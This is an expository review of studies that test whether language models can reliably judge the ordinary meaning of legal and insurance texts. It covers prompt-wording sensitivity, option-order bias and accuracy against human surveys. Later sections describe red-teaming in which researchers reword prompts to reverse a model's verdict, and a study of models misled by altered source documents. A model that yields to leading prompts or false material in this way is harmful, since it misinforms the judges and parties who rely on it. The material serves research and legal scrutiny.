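Arbel and Hoffman looked at the probabilities that davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, assigned to words that could fill the gap in "The ___ filing would determine the number of full years of marriage". This avoids the random variation that comes from sampling replies and counting them. The model gave "second" a probability of 94.72%, more than 100 times that of "first". Such figures are easier to compare as relative probabilities, which divide the probability of one answer by the combined probability of both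 and ignore every other word. The relative probability of "second" is more than 99%.

By the time Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to repeat the test, OpenAI had retired davinci-003. On GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, OpenAI's recommended replacement, the same prompt gave "first" a probability of 54.16%, more than twice that of "second". The relative probability of "second" had fallen from over 99% to under 34%, and a court that relied on the newer model would have reached the opposite result.

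The phrasing of the reply also mattered. In answering the same question, GPT-3.5 was twice as likely to choose "first" as "second" when its reply began "the ___ filing", but five times as likely to choose "second" as "first" when it began "the date of the ___ filing". Arbel and Hoffman had warned against taking these probabilities literally, since a sentence that starts with "The first filing" might go on to say that the first filing would *not* control.

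They had also suggested a remedy: making the model choose between fixed options. Grimmelmann and colleagues tried this with eight versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. Six leaned towards option A whichever date it stood for. Claude 3 Sonnet, from February 2024, gave A 96% when A was the first filing and 94% when A was the second. But Claude 3 Opus, also from February 2024, and a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 chose the second filing in either order. So not all of the newest models avoided the bias towards A.

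GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, though they often declined to choose. However, they were sensitive to the spouses' names. When Jennie filed for divorce and Mark had to pay, GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second filing 18.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% when the names were swapped. For GPT-4o, the same swap raised the rate from 23.5% to 47.3%. Nothing in the agreement makes the names relevant.

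### Different ways to read an answer

Arbel and Hoffman's article contains several other numbers that look like probabilities but come from quite different procedures. They asked GPT-4 how likely most policyholders were to expect an insurance policy to pay for a burglary, and it wrote "90%". The model produced that figure as text, the same way it produces any other word. Grimmelmann and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind it and found that GPT-4 had about a 54% chance of writing "90%" and about a 1% chance of writing "0%". Models also produce some numbers more often than others, even with nothing to rate. GPT-3.5 fills in "Rating = __ / 100" with 50 about 15% of the time and with 0 about 12% of the time.

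Arbel and Hoffman asked three chatbots to rate, on a scale up to 100, whether a disputed loan contract could reasonably be read as letting the borrower repay early. They asked each chatbot 100 times and got an average of about 41. A judge who saw the 90%, the 94.72% and the 41 in three different briefs could easily mistake them for the same kind of measurement.

Arbel and Hoffman tested the flood example without asking a chatbot a question, so they had no wording to vary. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to have similar lists. Arbel and Hoffman used ten models to measure how close the flood clause was to various natural and man-made causes of damage. The natural and man-made causes were mixed together along the scale, which Arbel and Hoffman took as support for the court's view that a flood can have a human cause. They used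 ten models because, as they acknowledged, results of this type are fragile.

Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated Arbel and Hoffman's analysis with the same models and terms but changed two technical choices: the point from which they measured similarity, and how they put the ten models on a common scale. Changing the scale weakened the result. Changing the reference point made the analysis fail Arbel and Hoffman's own quality check, which uses unrelated phrases such as "tears of joy". Making both changes separated the natural causes from the man-made ones, which reversed the original finding. Grimmelmann and colleagues consider all of these choices reasonable, but they object that Arbel and Hoffman never mention the ones they made, which a reader would have to find in the code.

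### When a paraphrase changes the question

A defender of the method can object that some rewordings change the question, and that the verdict should then change too. The objection has force in the loan dispute. Arbel and Hoffman asked whether the language was "reasonably susceptible" to a particular reading, which is a low bar. If a paraphrasing program turned this into "Does the contract allow early repayment?", the question would be about the best reading of the contract, and a careful person could answer "yes" to the original and "no" to the paraphrase. Even the casual landscaping question omits the words "ordinary meaning", and those words may lead a model to draw on legal writing.

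Errors of this kind are harder to catch in a large set. One person can check 20 paraphrases in a few minutes, but 2,000 paraphrases of each of five disputes make 10,000 questions. Any spread in the verdicts reflects both the model's sensitivity to wording and the paraphraser's mistakes. People could help separate the two by rating whether each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, or by answering a sample of the paraphrased questions. If their answers varied as much as the model's, the paraphrases would be the more likely cause.

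The objection can't explain all of the results, though. Swapping the spouses' names, reversing two options, or running the identical text again doesn't change what the question means, yet each changed some models' answers. So a wide spread of answers across thousands of machine paraphrases should count somewhat less as evidence of instability, but the models in these experiments would look unstable even without Choi's test. A busy judge can also accidentally change a question's meaning while typing it. The model's answer would then be misleading in court even if it was a good answer to the altered question.

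Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that a method need not give the same result under every variation. If coins tossed from two inches above a table land less fairly than coins tossed from two feet, a researcher can discard the low tosses. A researcher could likewise discard a poor wording of the landscaping question, but would first have to show that it is poor, which requires some independent idea of the right answer.

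### Steady answers and correct answers

Grimmelmann and colleagues describe two problems. The *reliability gap* is the lack of evidence that the method gives consistent results when irrelevant details change. The *epistemic gap* is the lack of evidence that the answers measure ordinary meaning, even if they are consistent. Trying to close one gap can widen the other. For example, a court could get much more consistent answers by fixing one model, one wording and one random seed. But it would then have to explain why it chose a model that favoured the second filing in the Famiglios' case when that model's successor favoured the first.

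Other experiments support the distinction between steadiness and accuracy. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that Claude 3.5 was far steadier than GPT-4o but agreed with the courts about as often (52.9% of answers for Claude 3.5 and 53.9% for GPT-4o). A model that picked a party at random in each case and repeated that answer every time would have been perfectly steady and right about half the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of language models that grade machine-written text, reports low agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. It also found that forcing a model to give the same rating every time reduced its agreement with human graders, so imposing steadiness may make a model somewhat less accurate.

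In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2025) measured the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, against eight rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on whether a legal text was ambiguous. Under the usual test, a text is ambiguous if it can reasonably have more than one meaning. Scher read the model's log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to possible answers, instead of running the prompts many times. GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the court half the time.

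Eight cases can't settle much, since four disagreements out of eight are compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The court rulings are also an unreliable benchmark. Scher cites Justice Kavanaugh's observation that judges disagree about how clear a text has to be before they call it unambiguous, so some of the mismatches may reflect a particular panel's threshold. And a ruling on ambiguity is a legal conclusion, which can differ from what a survey of ordinary speakers would show. Reading log-probabilities avoids sampling variation, but a different wording of the prompt would still have produced different log-probabilities.

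Arbel and Hoffman had already conceded some of these points in their 2024 article, which distinguishes a sensible result from a correct one and says the tools for querying models still need refinement and validation. It also suggests that more sophisticated models tend to converge on meaning, and advises judges to check one company's model against another's. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that models can converge for bad reasons, as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet did when both answered option A. This evidence does not settle whether better models converge for good reasons. Claude 3 Opus's consistent answer about the second filing is at least one result in Arbel and Hoffman's favour, but most of the findings here for named models concern systems from 2022 to 2024.

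Arbel and Hoffman's more recent paper, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), uses a task with a known answer. They took real contracts, masked a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it, so they could check each prediction against the original. A dispute over "landscaping" has no hidden term to check against, and the closest equivalent is to ask ordinary speakers what they think the word covers.

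## Controlled changes of question form and model

Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 language models on 138 insurance claims, using nine wordings for each. The same claims had been put to about 1,340 native English speakers in the United States in an earlier study, around 30 for each claim. The researchers checked whether a model's verdict stays the same when the wording changes and whether it matches what most people said. They regard both as minimum requirements, and consider a model that fails either one unfit for finding ordinary meaning, however fluent it is.

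### One claim in nine wordings

Each scenario consists of a clause based on a real insurance policy and a loss that the clause may or may not cover. In one scenario, Steve's car insurance covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". A minor accident damages the car's GPS navigation system, and he files a claim. The researchers told the models to consider only how ordinary speakers of English would understand "accessory" and then asked whether the insurance covers Steve. The prompt ended with "Final answer is:" because in trial runs this cue usually made a model answer "yes" or "no" immediately.

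The nine prompt variants, shortened and applied to Steve's claim, are as follows.

| Variant | Question | Reply that counts as "covered" | Minority verdicts, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | Is Steve covered, yes or no? | Yes | 188 |
| No/Yes | Is Steve covered, no or yes? | Yes | 275 |
| Negation | Is Steve not covered, yes or no? | No | 489 |
| Agreement | Do you agree that Steve is covered? | Yes | 501 |
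| Agreement with negation | Do you agree that Steve is not covered? | No | 1,045 |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that Steve is covered? | No | 1,256 |
| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree that Steve is not covered? | Yes | 918 |
| Options | A. Steve is covered. B. Steve is not covered. | A | 809 |
| Options flipped | A. Steve is not covered. B. Steve is covered. | B | 493 |

Someone who thinks that Steve is covered should say "yes" to the first question and "no" to "Do you disagree that Steve is covered?". The researchers count both replies as "covered". The last column shows how often each wording gave the minority verdict, which is the verdict that fewer of the nine wordings produced for the same model and scenario. (The paper prints a total of 4,975 for this column, but the rows add up to 5,974.)

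For each prompt, the researchers read the probabilities that the model gave to the possible first words of its reply, added up those for the different spellings of "yes" and of "no", and took the answer with the larger total as the verdict. This avoids the random variation that comes from sampling replies and counting them. Unlike Choi's machine paraphrases, the nine fixed wordings are few enough for a reader to check that they all mean the same thing.

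Fourteen of the 15 models are open, meaning anyone can download them. They include eight versions of Meta's Llama, with 1 to 70 billion weights, and fewer models from the OLMo, Gemma and Mistral families. The fifteenth is OpenAI's GPT-4. About half of the open models are *base* models, which have had no instruction tuning. Judges are unlikely to consult base models, but the researchers included them to test Newsom's argument from training data, since training on that data alone produces a base model.

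### Verdicts on the plain question

With the plain yes-or-no wording, the models differed widely in how many of the 138 claims they accepted. In 84 scenarios, most of the people surveyed said "covered".

| Model | "Covered" verdicts, base version | "Covered" verdicts, tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 138 | 138 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 127 | 53 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80 | 0 |
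| Llama, 70 billion | 28 | 59 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 39 | 131 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | not tested | 75 |
| GPT-2-medium | 5 | none |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 77 |

Llama-8B-Instruct, the tuned version with 8 billion weights, rejected every claim. Both versions of Llama-1B accepted every claim. Three more models each gave the same verdict in at least 127 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues compare these six models to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day by coincidence. When Llama-1B accepts Steve's claim, we learn nothing about the word "accessory", because the model would also have accepted a claim that nearly everyone rejects.

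Tuning raised Gemma's count from 39 to 131 and lowered Llama-8B's from 80 to 0, although tuning involves far less text than the original training. A defender of Newsom's argument could reply that base models are bad at answering questions of any kind, so tuning may let a model express what it had already learned. But the tuned models don't agree with one another either. Their counts range from 0 to 138, even though all of them were trained on enormous amounts of English. Exposure to ordinary usage may be necessary for a good verdict, but these results show that it isn't enough.

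Accepting close to the human count of 84 claims is weak evidence that a model judges meaning as people do. OLMo-2's base version accepted 70, but its probabilities were almost unrelated to people's answers on the individual scenarios.

### How often a new wording changes the verdict

Fifteen models each judged 138 scenarios, giving 2,070 model-scenario pairs. In 2,061 of them, at least one of the nine wordings produced "covered" and at least one produced "not covered". The other nine pairs were unanimous. Five came from GPT-4, three from Llama-8B-Instruct and one from Ministral. The three from Llama-8B-Instruct should not count in its favor, because it answered "not covered" to every claim in the plain wording, so its unanimous verdicts had to be "not covered" too.

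This standard is strict, because a different verdict on just one of the nine wordings breaks unanimity. Still, the overall result is surprisingly poor. If each verdict were a coin toss, all nine would match about once in 256 tries, or for about eight of the 2,070 pairs.

GPT-4 did much better than that average suggests:

| Wordings that gave the majority verdict | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
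|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, GPT-4 | 4 | 9 | 57 | 63 | 5 |

GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. With random verdicts, like coin tosses, this would happen in only about 18% of scenarios. A wording drawn at random would have produced a verdict different from GPT-4's majority verdict for the scenario about 18% of the time, compared with 32% for all 15 models together.

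Arbel and Hoffman complain that Choi's study reports how widely a model's answers spread but not how often the verdict flips, which is what matters to a court. The complaint is reasonable, because a model's answers could range from 70% to 95% "yes" across thousands of paraphrases without the verdict ever changing. Purushothama and colleagues avoid this problem by counting flips. They found that GPT-4's flips were common but far from random, and that most scenarios had a clear majority verdict.

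At the other extreme, Llama-1B-Instruct split five to four in 129 scenarios, which the test's design explains. A model that always says "yes" and always picks option A would be scored as "covered" on five wordings and "not covered" on four, because "yes" means "covered" in some wordings and "not covered" in others. A model that always says "no" also splits five to four. A five-to-four split can therefore mean either that the case is difficult for the model or that the model gives the same answer regardless of the question.

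The larger models also favoured particular answers. The base version of Llama-70B answered "covered" in 83% of scenarios when that was option A and in 4% when the researchers swapped the two options, so it was mostly choosing A. Swapping the options barely affected the tuned version (32% and 34%), but changing the wording had a large effect. It answered "covered" in 43% of scenarios under the plain wording and in 93% when asked whether it *disagreed* that the policyholder was covered.

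### Doubt about the word, or trouble with "not"

One objection to these results is that the models may have had no difficulty with "accessory", only with "not" and "disagree". Two teams the paper cites, led by García-Ferrero and Truong, found in 2023 that language models handle negation badly. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people also find "Do you disagree that Steve is not covered?" hard. The people in the survey got a plain question, so we can't tell from their answers how often the other eight wordings would have confused them.

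Much of the evidence supports the objection. Four wordings produced 67% of all minority verdicts: disagreement, agreement with negation, disagreement with negation, and options. The first three contain "not" or "disagree" in the question itself, as does the plain negation wording, and together these four account for 62% of minority verdicts. The researchers also measured how far each wording shifted a model's probabilities from those it gave in the plain wording, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). "Do you disagree that … is not covered" caused the largest shift in five of the 15 models, including a shift of 0.56 in GPT-4.

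The tuned Llama-70B, for example, answered "no" in 87% of scenarios when asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, in 93% when asked whether it disagreed that he was covered, and in 92% when asked whether it disagreed that he was not covered. No consistent view of coverage could produce all three figures. The simplest explanation is that negative words in the question made the answer "no" more likely.

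The scoring of one wording may also be flawed. If a friend asks "Is Steve not covered?" and you say "no", you probably mean "no, he isn't", but the researchers count that reply as "covered". On this wording, the tuned Llama-70B's verdicts were the opposite of the human answers, as they would be if its "no" meant "no, he isn't". Purushothama and colleagues describe such results as answering the wrong question, but a survey of people would have the same ambiguity. The effect on the totals is limited because this wording produced only 8% of the minority verdicts.

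Even so, negation doesn't account for all the disagreement. After the researchers removed the four worst wordings, the remaining five all agreed in only 33% of pairs. One of those five was the negation wording, so this test doesn't fully exclude the effect of negation. The two wordings with lettered options, which require no understanding of "disagree", together produced 22% of the minority verdicts.

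The mildest change, from "yes or no?" to "no or yes?", leaves the question's meaning the same, but it changed the verdict in between 4% and 22% of the 2,070 pairs. Whenever the two wordings gave different verdicts, one of them must have given the minority verdict. Together they produced 463 minority verdicts, so they differed in at most 463 pairs. One produced 87 more minority verdicts than the other, so they differed in at least 87. Some of the agreement comes from models that give the same answer whatever they are asked.

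The remedy depends on the cause of the flips. A court can avoid trouble with "not" by avoiding negative questions, but no wording will settle a truly borderline case. The researchers' public data could help distinguish the two causes. Flips caused by doubt about the disputed word should cluster in the scenarios that also divided people, while flips caused by negation should be about as common in the easy cases.

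The objection is also only partly reassuring. An insurer's lawyer could naturally type "Would you agree that this is not covered?", and the matching prompt variant was the second most frequent source of minority verdicts. If a model gives the wrong verdict because it misread "not", the person relying on it is still misinformed, even if the model understood "accessory".

### A verdict from the first word

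Another objection is that the measurement may not capture the answer a chatbot would actually give. A chatbot rarely answers a legal question with one word. It might begin "Based on the policy's definition", discuss the clause and then reach a verdict. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word may be a poor guide to that verdict, in which case the scoring method produced some of the flips. Wang and colleagues (2024) made a related point about tuned models in a paper whose title calls them "More Robust Multiple Choice Selectors than You Think".

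The objection is strongest for the weakest models. In Llama-1B, neither "yes" nor "no" ever received a probability above 29%, so at least 42% always went to other words. In GPT-2-medium the highest figure was 31%. The scoring still assigns a verdict by comparing only "yes" and "no". When "yes" is at 15% and "no" at 14%, a flip between them tells us very little. GPT-4 and the tuned versions of OLMo-2 and Gemma, by contrast, used nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%, so their verdicts could be decisive.

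Purushothama and colleagues anticipated the problem and compared their scores with the replies the models wrote. They concluded that scoring the first word was the more robust method. They read all 1,242 of Llama-70B's replies and found only 14 (about 1%) that might not fit the scoring. Each of the 14 gave a verdict in words instead of A or B.

This check answers the objection that the scores misrepresent what the models said. But the cue "Final answer is:" prompted the models to answer immediately, so the check does not show what they would have said if they had been able to write more first. The figures are therefore best read as describing immediate answers. A model that first writes out its reasons might be more stable, which could be tested with reasoning models. The researchers also concede that judges probably phrase their questions differently, though they think their plain wording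 covers a wide range of realistic phrasings.

### Agreement with people

To compare models with people, the researchers subtracted each model's probability for "not covered" from its probability for "covered". The difference, Δ, runs from −1, when the model assigns all probability to "not covered", to +1, when it assigns all probability to "covered". If a model matched public opinion perfectly, the share of people who say "covered" would equal 0.5Δ + 0.5.

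They then fitted a straight line to the 138 scenarios and calculated R-squared, the proportion of the variation in human answers that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). GPT-4 did best, with 0.60, and the tuned Llama-70B reached 0.52, both in the plain wording. No other model got above 0.27 in any wording. The tuned Llama-70B's result depended heavily on the wording, and in some versions the line sloped the wrong way.

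An R-squared of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, which many social scientists would call strong, though Purushothama and colleagues call it moderate. The human figures are also somewhat noisy. If the public were evenly divided on a scenario, a sample of 30 answers would still split 60 to 40 or wider more than a third of the time, so even a perfect model would have an R-squared below 1. However, the scenarios have been public since 2023, and the researchers could not rule out that a model had been trained on them, which would give it an unfair advantage.

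The line for GPT-4 has a slope of 0.26, about half the 0.5 that a perfect match would have. It predicts that about 82% of people would say "covered" when GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", and about 30% when GPT-4 put it all on "not covered". GPT-4's probabilities thus tended to be more extreme than the public's split between the two answers. An earlier study that used the same scenarios with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, likewise found that the model overestimated how much people agree.

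A court usually needs a yes or a no, so the researchers also turned each model's Δ into a prediction of what most people said. They used the human data to set the cut-off. For GPT-4 it was −0.25, so a slight lean towards "not covered" still counted as a prediction of "covered". With this cut-off, GPT-4 matched the human majority in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". A judge with a new dispute has no survey to find the best cut-off, so 83% probably overstates how accurate GPT-4 would be in practice.

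Purushothama and colleagues say that being wrong in one case out of six defeats the purpose of such a tool. Eric Martínez found almost the same error rate but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), which uses words from real American cases, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of items, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Martínez argues that this is at least as good as the courts' own record of matching ordinary speakers. They therefore disagree mainly about the standard, not the data. Martínez's comparison is more useful to a judge who has to decide the case somehow, but only if the judge would otherwise have relied on intuition and not on a survey.

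Missing the majority is hardly a fault when people split 16 to 14, but it is much more serious when most people agree, as they did in one case that GPT-4 got wrong. Belinda has home insurance against "Escape of Water", which the policy defines as damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". She fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Only 17% of people said that Belinda was covered, but GPT-4 strongly preferred "covered", with a Δ of 0.85.

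The obvious reason to reject Belinda's claim is that paint isn't water. But the researchers instructed the models to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is clearly an internal source. The survey participants did not get this instruction. They read the policy and the story and then said whether she was covered. GPT-4 may have given a fair answer about "internal source" and been marked wrong for overlooking "water". This would not make the model reliable, since a careful reader would notice the paint anyway. But it does suggest that naming one disputed phrase in a prompt can lead a model to overlook the word that decides the case.

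In a recent defence, Arbel and Hoffman argue that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so lawyers can choose when to rely on the model and when to be sceptical. GPT-4 showed very little uncertainty about Belinda's paint, so a lawyer who followed this advice would have relied on it in the wrong case. One example can't refute the idea, but someone would have to check the measure against human answers before a lawyer could trust it.

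Part of the mismatch may arise because the models had only two verdicts to choose from, while the people surveyed could also answer "can't decide". *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tested models with a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say", on questions that three people had also answered. Encouragingly, every model chose this option more often when the people split two to one than when they agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers. But most of the models chose it too often, and their most common mismatch with an individual person was choosing it when that person had picked a side.

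Newer chatbots also seem to agree with one another more than people do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 difficult questions about what is reasonable in law. The models' typical answers usually fell within the human range, but their answers varied much less than people's. The models leaned systematically higher or lower than people on 19 of the questions. The gap was extreme on only four, meaning that a randomly chosen model answer would fall on the same side of a randomly chosen human one at least 80% of the time. The models also appeared somewhat more favourable to governments and corporations. The study asked about reasonableness and not the meaning of words, so we can't assume the same lean in an insurance dispute, but it is worth checking for because it could hurt policyholders.

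### Whether reasoning removes the problem

If judgments are unstable mostly because models answer without reasoning first and mishandle negatives, a reasoning model should give more stable judgments. Before answering, it can work out in writing that disagreeing with "Steve is not covered" means saying he is covered.

In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Dawson Petersen and two of the researchers behind the first study, Purushothama and Schneider, tested this by running OpenAI's GPT-5 with and without reasoning on materials based on the same insurance scenarios. They used fewer wordings and collected new answers from people. Purushothama and colleagues summarise the results without giving figures. They say that with reasoning, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, but its verdicts still did not correlate well with human ones. The title contains the slightly weaker claim that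 reasoning models "can Diverge from Human Consensus".

The first half of this result supports the objection about negation. Reasoning gives a model no new information about how people use "accessory", so if it makes the verdicts steadier, much of the earlier variation probably came from the form of the question. The second half is another case of verdicts that are steady but inaccurate, and a judge who got the same verdict from several wordings would have no sign of the inaccuracy. This is only one model, though, and a smaller set of wordings gives its verdicts fewer chances to flip. Its record therefore isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 125 out of 138.

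*When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* suggests one reason why more reasoning might not bring a model closer to ordinary speakers. When models classified clauses from employment contracts, they did worse as their reasoning effort increased. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in this way, scored highest, ahead of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. The researchers attribute the decline to models treating ambiguous legal terms too critically, not to a failure to understand the law or follow instructions. The same habit could distort judgments about ordinary words. Most people know at once whether they would call a GPS device an accessory, and a model that deliberates over it at length may judge the word more as a lawyer would. But classifying contract clauses is a job for experts, and nobody has shown that overthinking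 explains GPT-5's divergence on the insurance scenarios.

The length of a model's reasoning may weakly indicate that a question is contested. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked people and models how likely various statements were, given some background. GPT-5 tended to write longer chains of reasoning on items where people's ratings were more spread out, although the correlation was only 0.30. The study also tried to make the models' answers vary as human answers do by assigning them different personalities and backgrounds. Neither reproduced the range of human answers, which counts against simulating a survey by telling one model to play many different people.

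A model that gives stable yes-or-no verdicts may still give unstable explanations. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) reports how GPT-5 interpreted a single scholarly footnote under two base prompts and three kinds of nudge. The readings shifted with the prompt, and none matched a particular published interpretation that takes the footnote as a rebuke. The author suspects that tuning for agreeable replies may be part of the reason. Interpreting a footnote differs from interpreting an insurance policy, but it resembles Newsom's open-ended requests for definitions more than a forced choice between "yes" and "no" does.

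### Models released in 2026

Neither of the two studies of the insurance scenarios includes a model released in 2026. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) includes two such models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, but its insurance questions test whether they can follow a chain of exceptions, in which one clause removes cover and another restores it. GPT-5.3 gave the correct verdict in seven of 11 construction-insurance scenarios, and GPT-5.4, set to low reasoning effort, did so in all 11. With so few scenarios, the true rates could be anywhere from about 35% to 85% for GPT-5.3 and from about 74% to 100% for GPT-5.4.

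An earlier version of the paper had reported seven out of 11 for GPT-5.4 as well. That figure was withdrawn after a repeat run on the same scenarios got all 11 right and no surviving program could reproduce the original result. In another part of the study, GPT-5.4 gave a wrong verdict on one scenario, but the same prompt produced the right one in April 2026. The newer models may well be better at following policies. But once the terms are clear, whether an exception applies is a matter of logic, so getting all 11 scenarios right does not show whether a model would call Steve's GPS device an accessory, or whether it would still do so when the question contains "not".

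## Prompts written to obtain the opposite answer

Waldon and colleagues edited Newsom's questions by hand until a model gave the opposite answer. Engineers call this *red-teaming*, attacking a system to find its weak points. In the insurance experiment, by contrast, the nine wordings followed a fixed scheme, and the researchers weren't trying to get a particular verdict. Lee and Egbert had already reversed a ChatGPT answer by telling it that it was wrong, but no judge would print that exchange in an opinion. Waldon and colleagues looked for edits that a careful judge could publish without embarrassment.

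They used Ministral-8B-Instruct, a tuned open model from Mistral AI with 8 billion weights. They set the temperature to 0.1 and fixed the random seed. As a control, they first entered Newsom's questions unchanged and got similar replies to his. Ministral answered that installing the trampoline "can be considered a form of landscaping", though "hardscaping" (building with stone, concrete and other non-living materials) was more accurate. It described hardscaping as a subset of landscaping, so this was a qualified "yes". It defined "physically restrained" as held back or prevented from moving "by physical force or means".

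### "If not, what would you call it?"

Waldon and colleagues then added one sentence to the trampoline question: "If not, what would you call it?" Ministral's new reply was that the work is "not typically considered 'landscaping' in the traditional sense", with four suggested alternative names, including "Recreational Structure Installation". The verdict on the trampoline changed while the definition of landscaping hardly did. Both replies include patios, walkways and retaining walls, so Snell's retaining walls would count as landscaping even under the second.

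The added sentence raises the possibility that the work isn't landscaping without claiming so, and people tend to ask such a question when they already have doubts. The model's training text probably contains many questions of this kind followed by a "no" and a better name. A "no" also lets the model answer both halves of the prompt, since the second half applies only if the answer to the first is "no". Both explanations are plausible, but Waldon and colleagues didn't test either.

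Waldon and colleagues say the addition is neutral and not biased towards "no". Its literal wording doesn't favour "no", but it gives the model a follow-up task only if the answer is "no". The opposite addition would be "If so, what kind of landscaping is it?" If the two additions pushed the verdict in opposite directions, neither would be neutral, but Waldon and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also didn't put the edited question to people, whose answers might have shifted too.

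It is hard to find an indisputably neutral wording. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and needed a neutral question as a baseline. Agreement varied even among wordings that don't reveal what the user wants to hear. On average, the models agreed 48% of the time with questions like "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the prompt also named the alternative, Willow, and 71% when the question was "Should I go with Luna?" That last question is slightly different, because a name can be good enough without being the better one.

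The addition is therefore less neutral than Waldon and colleagues claim, but this hardly weakens their warning, because few readers would have objected if Newsom had printed the longer question in his appendix.

### "The ordinary meaning" and "kinds of meanings"

For the robbery case, Waldon and colleagues replaced Newsom's "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" with "In ordinary English, what kinds of meanings are associated with the phrase 'physically restrained'?" Ministral listed six meanings, the last of which was a "broader sense" that covers feelings of being held back "emotionally or psychologically". This sense could help a prosecutor, since only fear had kept the cashier in place. Waldon and colleagues point out that it is consistent with the Eleventh Circuit's earlier decisions.

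This edit works because "what kinds of meanings" presupposes that there are several, just as "Where did you park?" presupposes that you drove. The model therefore has to supply a list. Some of Ministral's entries are the same meaning in different settings, such as a hospital or a sports match. "Associated with" is also looser than "meaning of", because a phrase can be associated with feelings that it doesn't mean.

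Newsom's question, which asks for "the ordinary meaning", also presupposes that there is exactly one. Waldon and colleagues argue elsewhere in the same article that "physically restrained" is indeterminate without context, because "restrained" can describe either what others do to a person or how a person behaves. They cite two news reports that used "verbally restrained", one for a senator whom a colleague had talked out of a fight and the other for a baseball pitcher who was careful about what he said. If they are right, the plural question was the better one. But Ministral's list includes an emotional meaning and omits the self-restrained sense that the linguists found.

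Waldon and colleagues say that the new reply "clearly contradicts" the original. That is fair for the trampoline, because the question about landscaping was the same and the verdict changed, but it is too strong for "physically restrained." Both replies about that phrase begin with almost the same definition, and a dictionary can list a main sense and a figurative one without contradicting itself. Waldon and colleagues also read the new reply's closing sentence, about limits on a person's physical freedom, as covering restraint with or without force, but the reply doesn't say that. Ministral answered a different question from Newsom's, though a judge could still mistakenly treat its answer as settling his, and a lawyer could quote the sixth definition without mentioning the five before it.

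### One small model and one run of each prompt

Waldon and colleagues call their demonstration a proof of concept. They tested one model on two phrases, and each reply comes from a single run with one random seed, so they don't claim that the replies are typical. They also accept that larger models may be harder to steer than Ministral, which is smaller than the models behind the chatbots Newsom used. They refer readers to Choi's study for a systematic test.

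A single run leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. Both trampoline replies begin "Installing an in-ground trampoline", then one continues with "can" and the other with "is". At a temperature of 0.1, a small change in the probabilities at that point could be enough to switch the word. If the edit had shifted the odds between the two words from 55–45 to 45–55 before the temperature was applied, the chance of drawing "can" would have fallen from 88% to 12%. A much larger shift could also have caused the reversal, and we can't tell from the replies alone which occurred. A reversal by this model is unsurprising, though, since Purushothama and colleagues found it unanimous on only one insurance scenario.

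Larger models may be no better at resisting such prompts. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, gave seven models legal questions along with source texts that they had altered, for example by changing the date when a law took effect. The prompt told the models that they could disregard misleading material. Larger models tended to be more easily misled, and the researchers link this to larger models being better at following instructions. The study is only indirect evidence here, because its questions were about which European Union laws were in force, not what words mean, and a false document is a stronger influence than "If not, what would you call it?"

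### Prejudiced prompting

Waldon and colleagues warn that with prejudiced prompting, the model will only appear to inform the judge's decision. In a 2024 article, Arbel and Hoffman had already discussed "leading prompts", queries that steer a model towards a desired answer. The idea of prejudiced prompting is a useful addition because it also covers questions that look fair and judges who mean well. A judge who doubts that a trampoline is landscaping may naturally type "If not, what would you call it?" The model replies "not typically", which looks to the judge like independent support.

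Research on human readers makes it plausible that a judge could settle on a reply that favors their own view without intending to. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment by Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), who found that even readers' judgments of whether a text is ambiguous vary with their policy preferences. Waldon and colleagues cite work on *false consensus bias*, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. This bias gives a judge another reason to stop at the first reply that agrees with them.

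Lawyers and expert witnesses can make the same mistake. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026) warns about a lawyer who is eager to confirm a theory and asks an AI tool a leading question. Coan and Surden (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* that answers about the US Constitution are also highly sensitive to the wording of prompts and to counterarguments.

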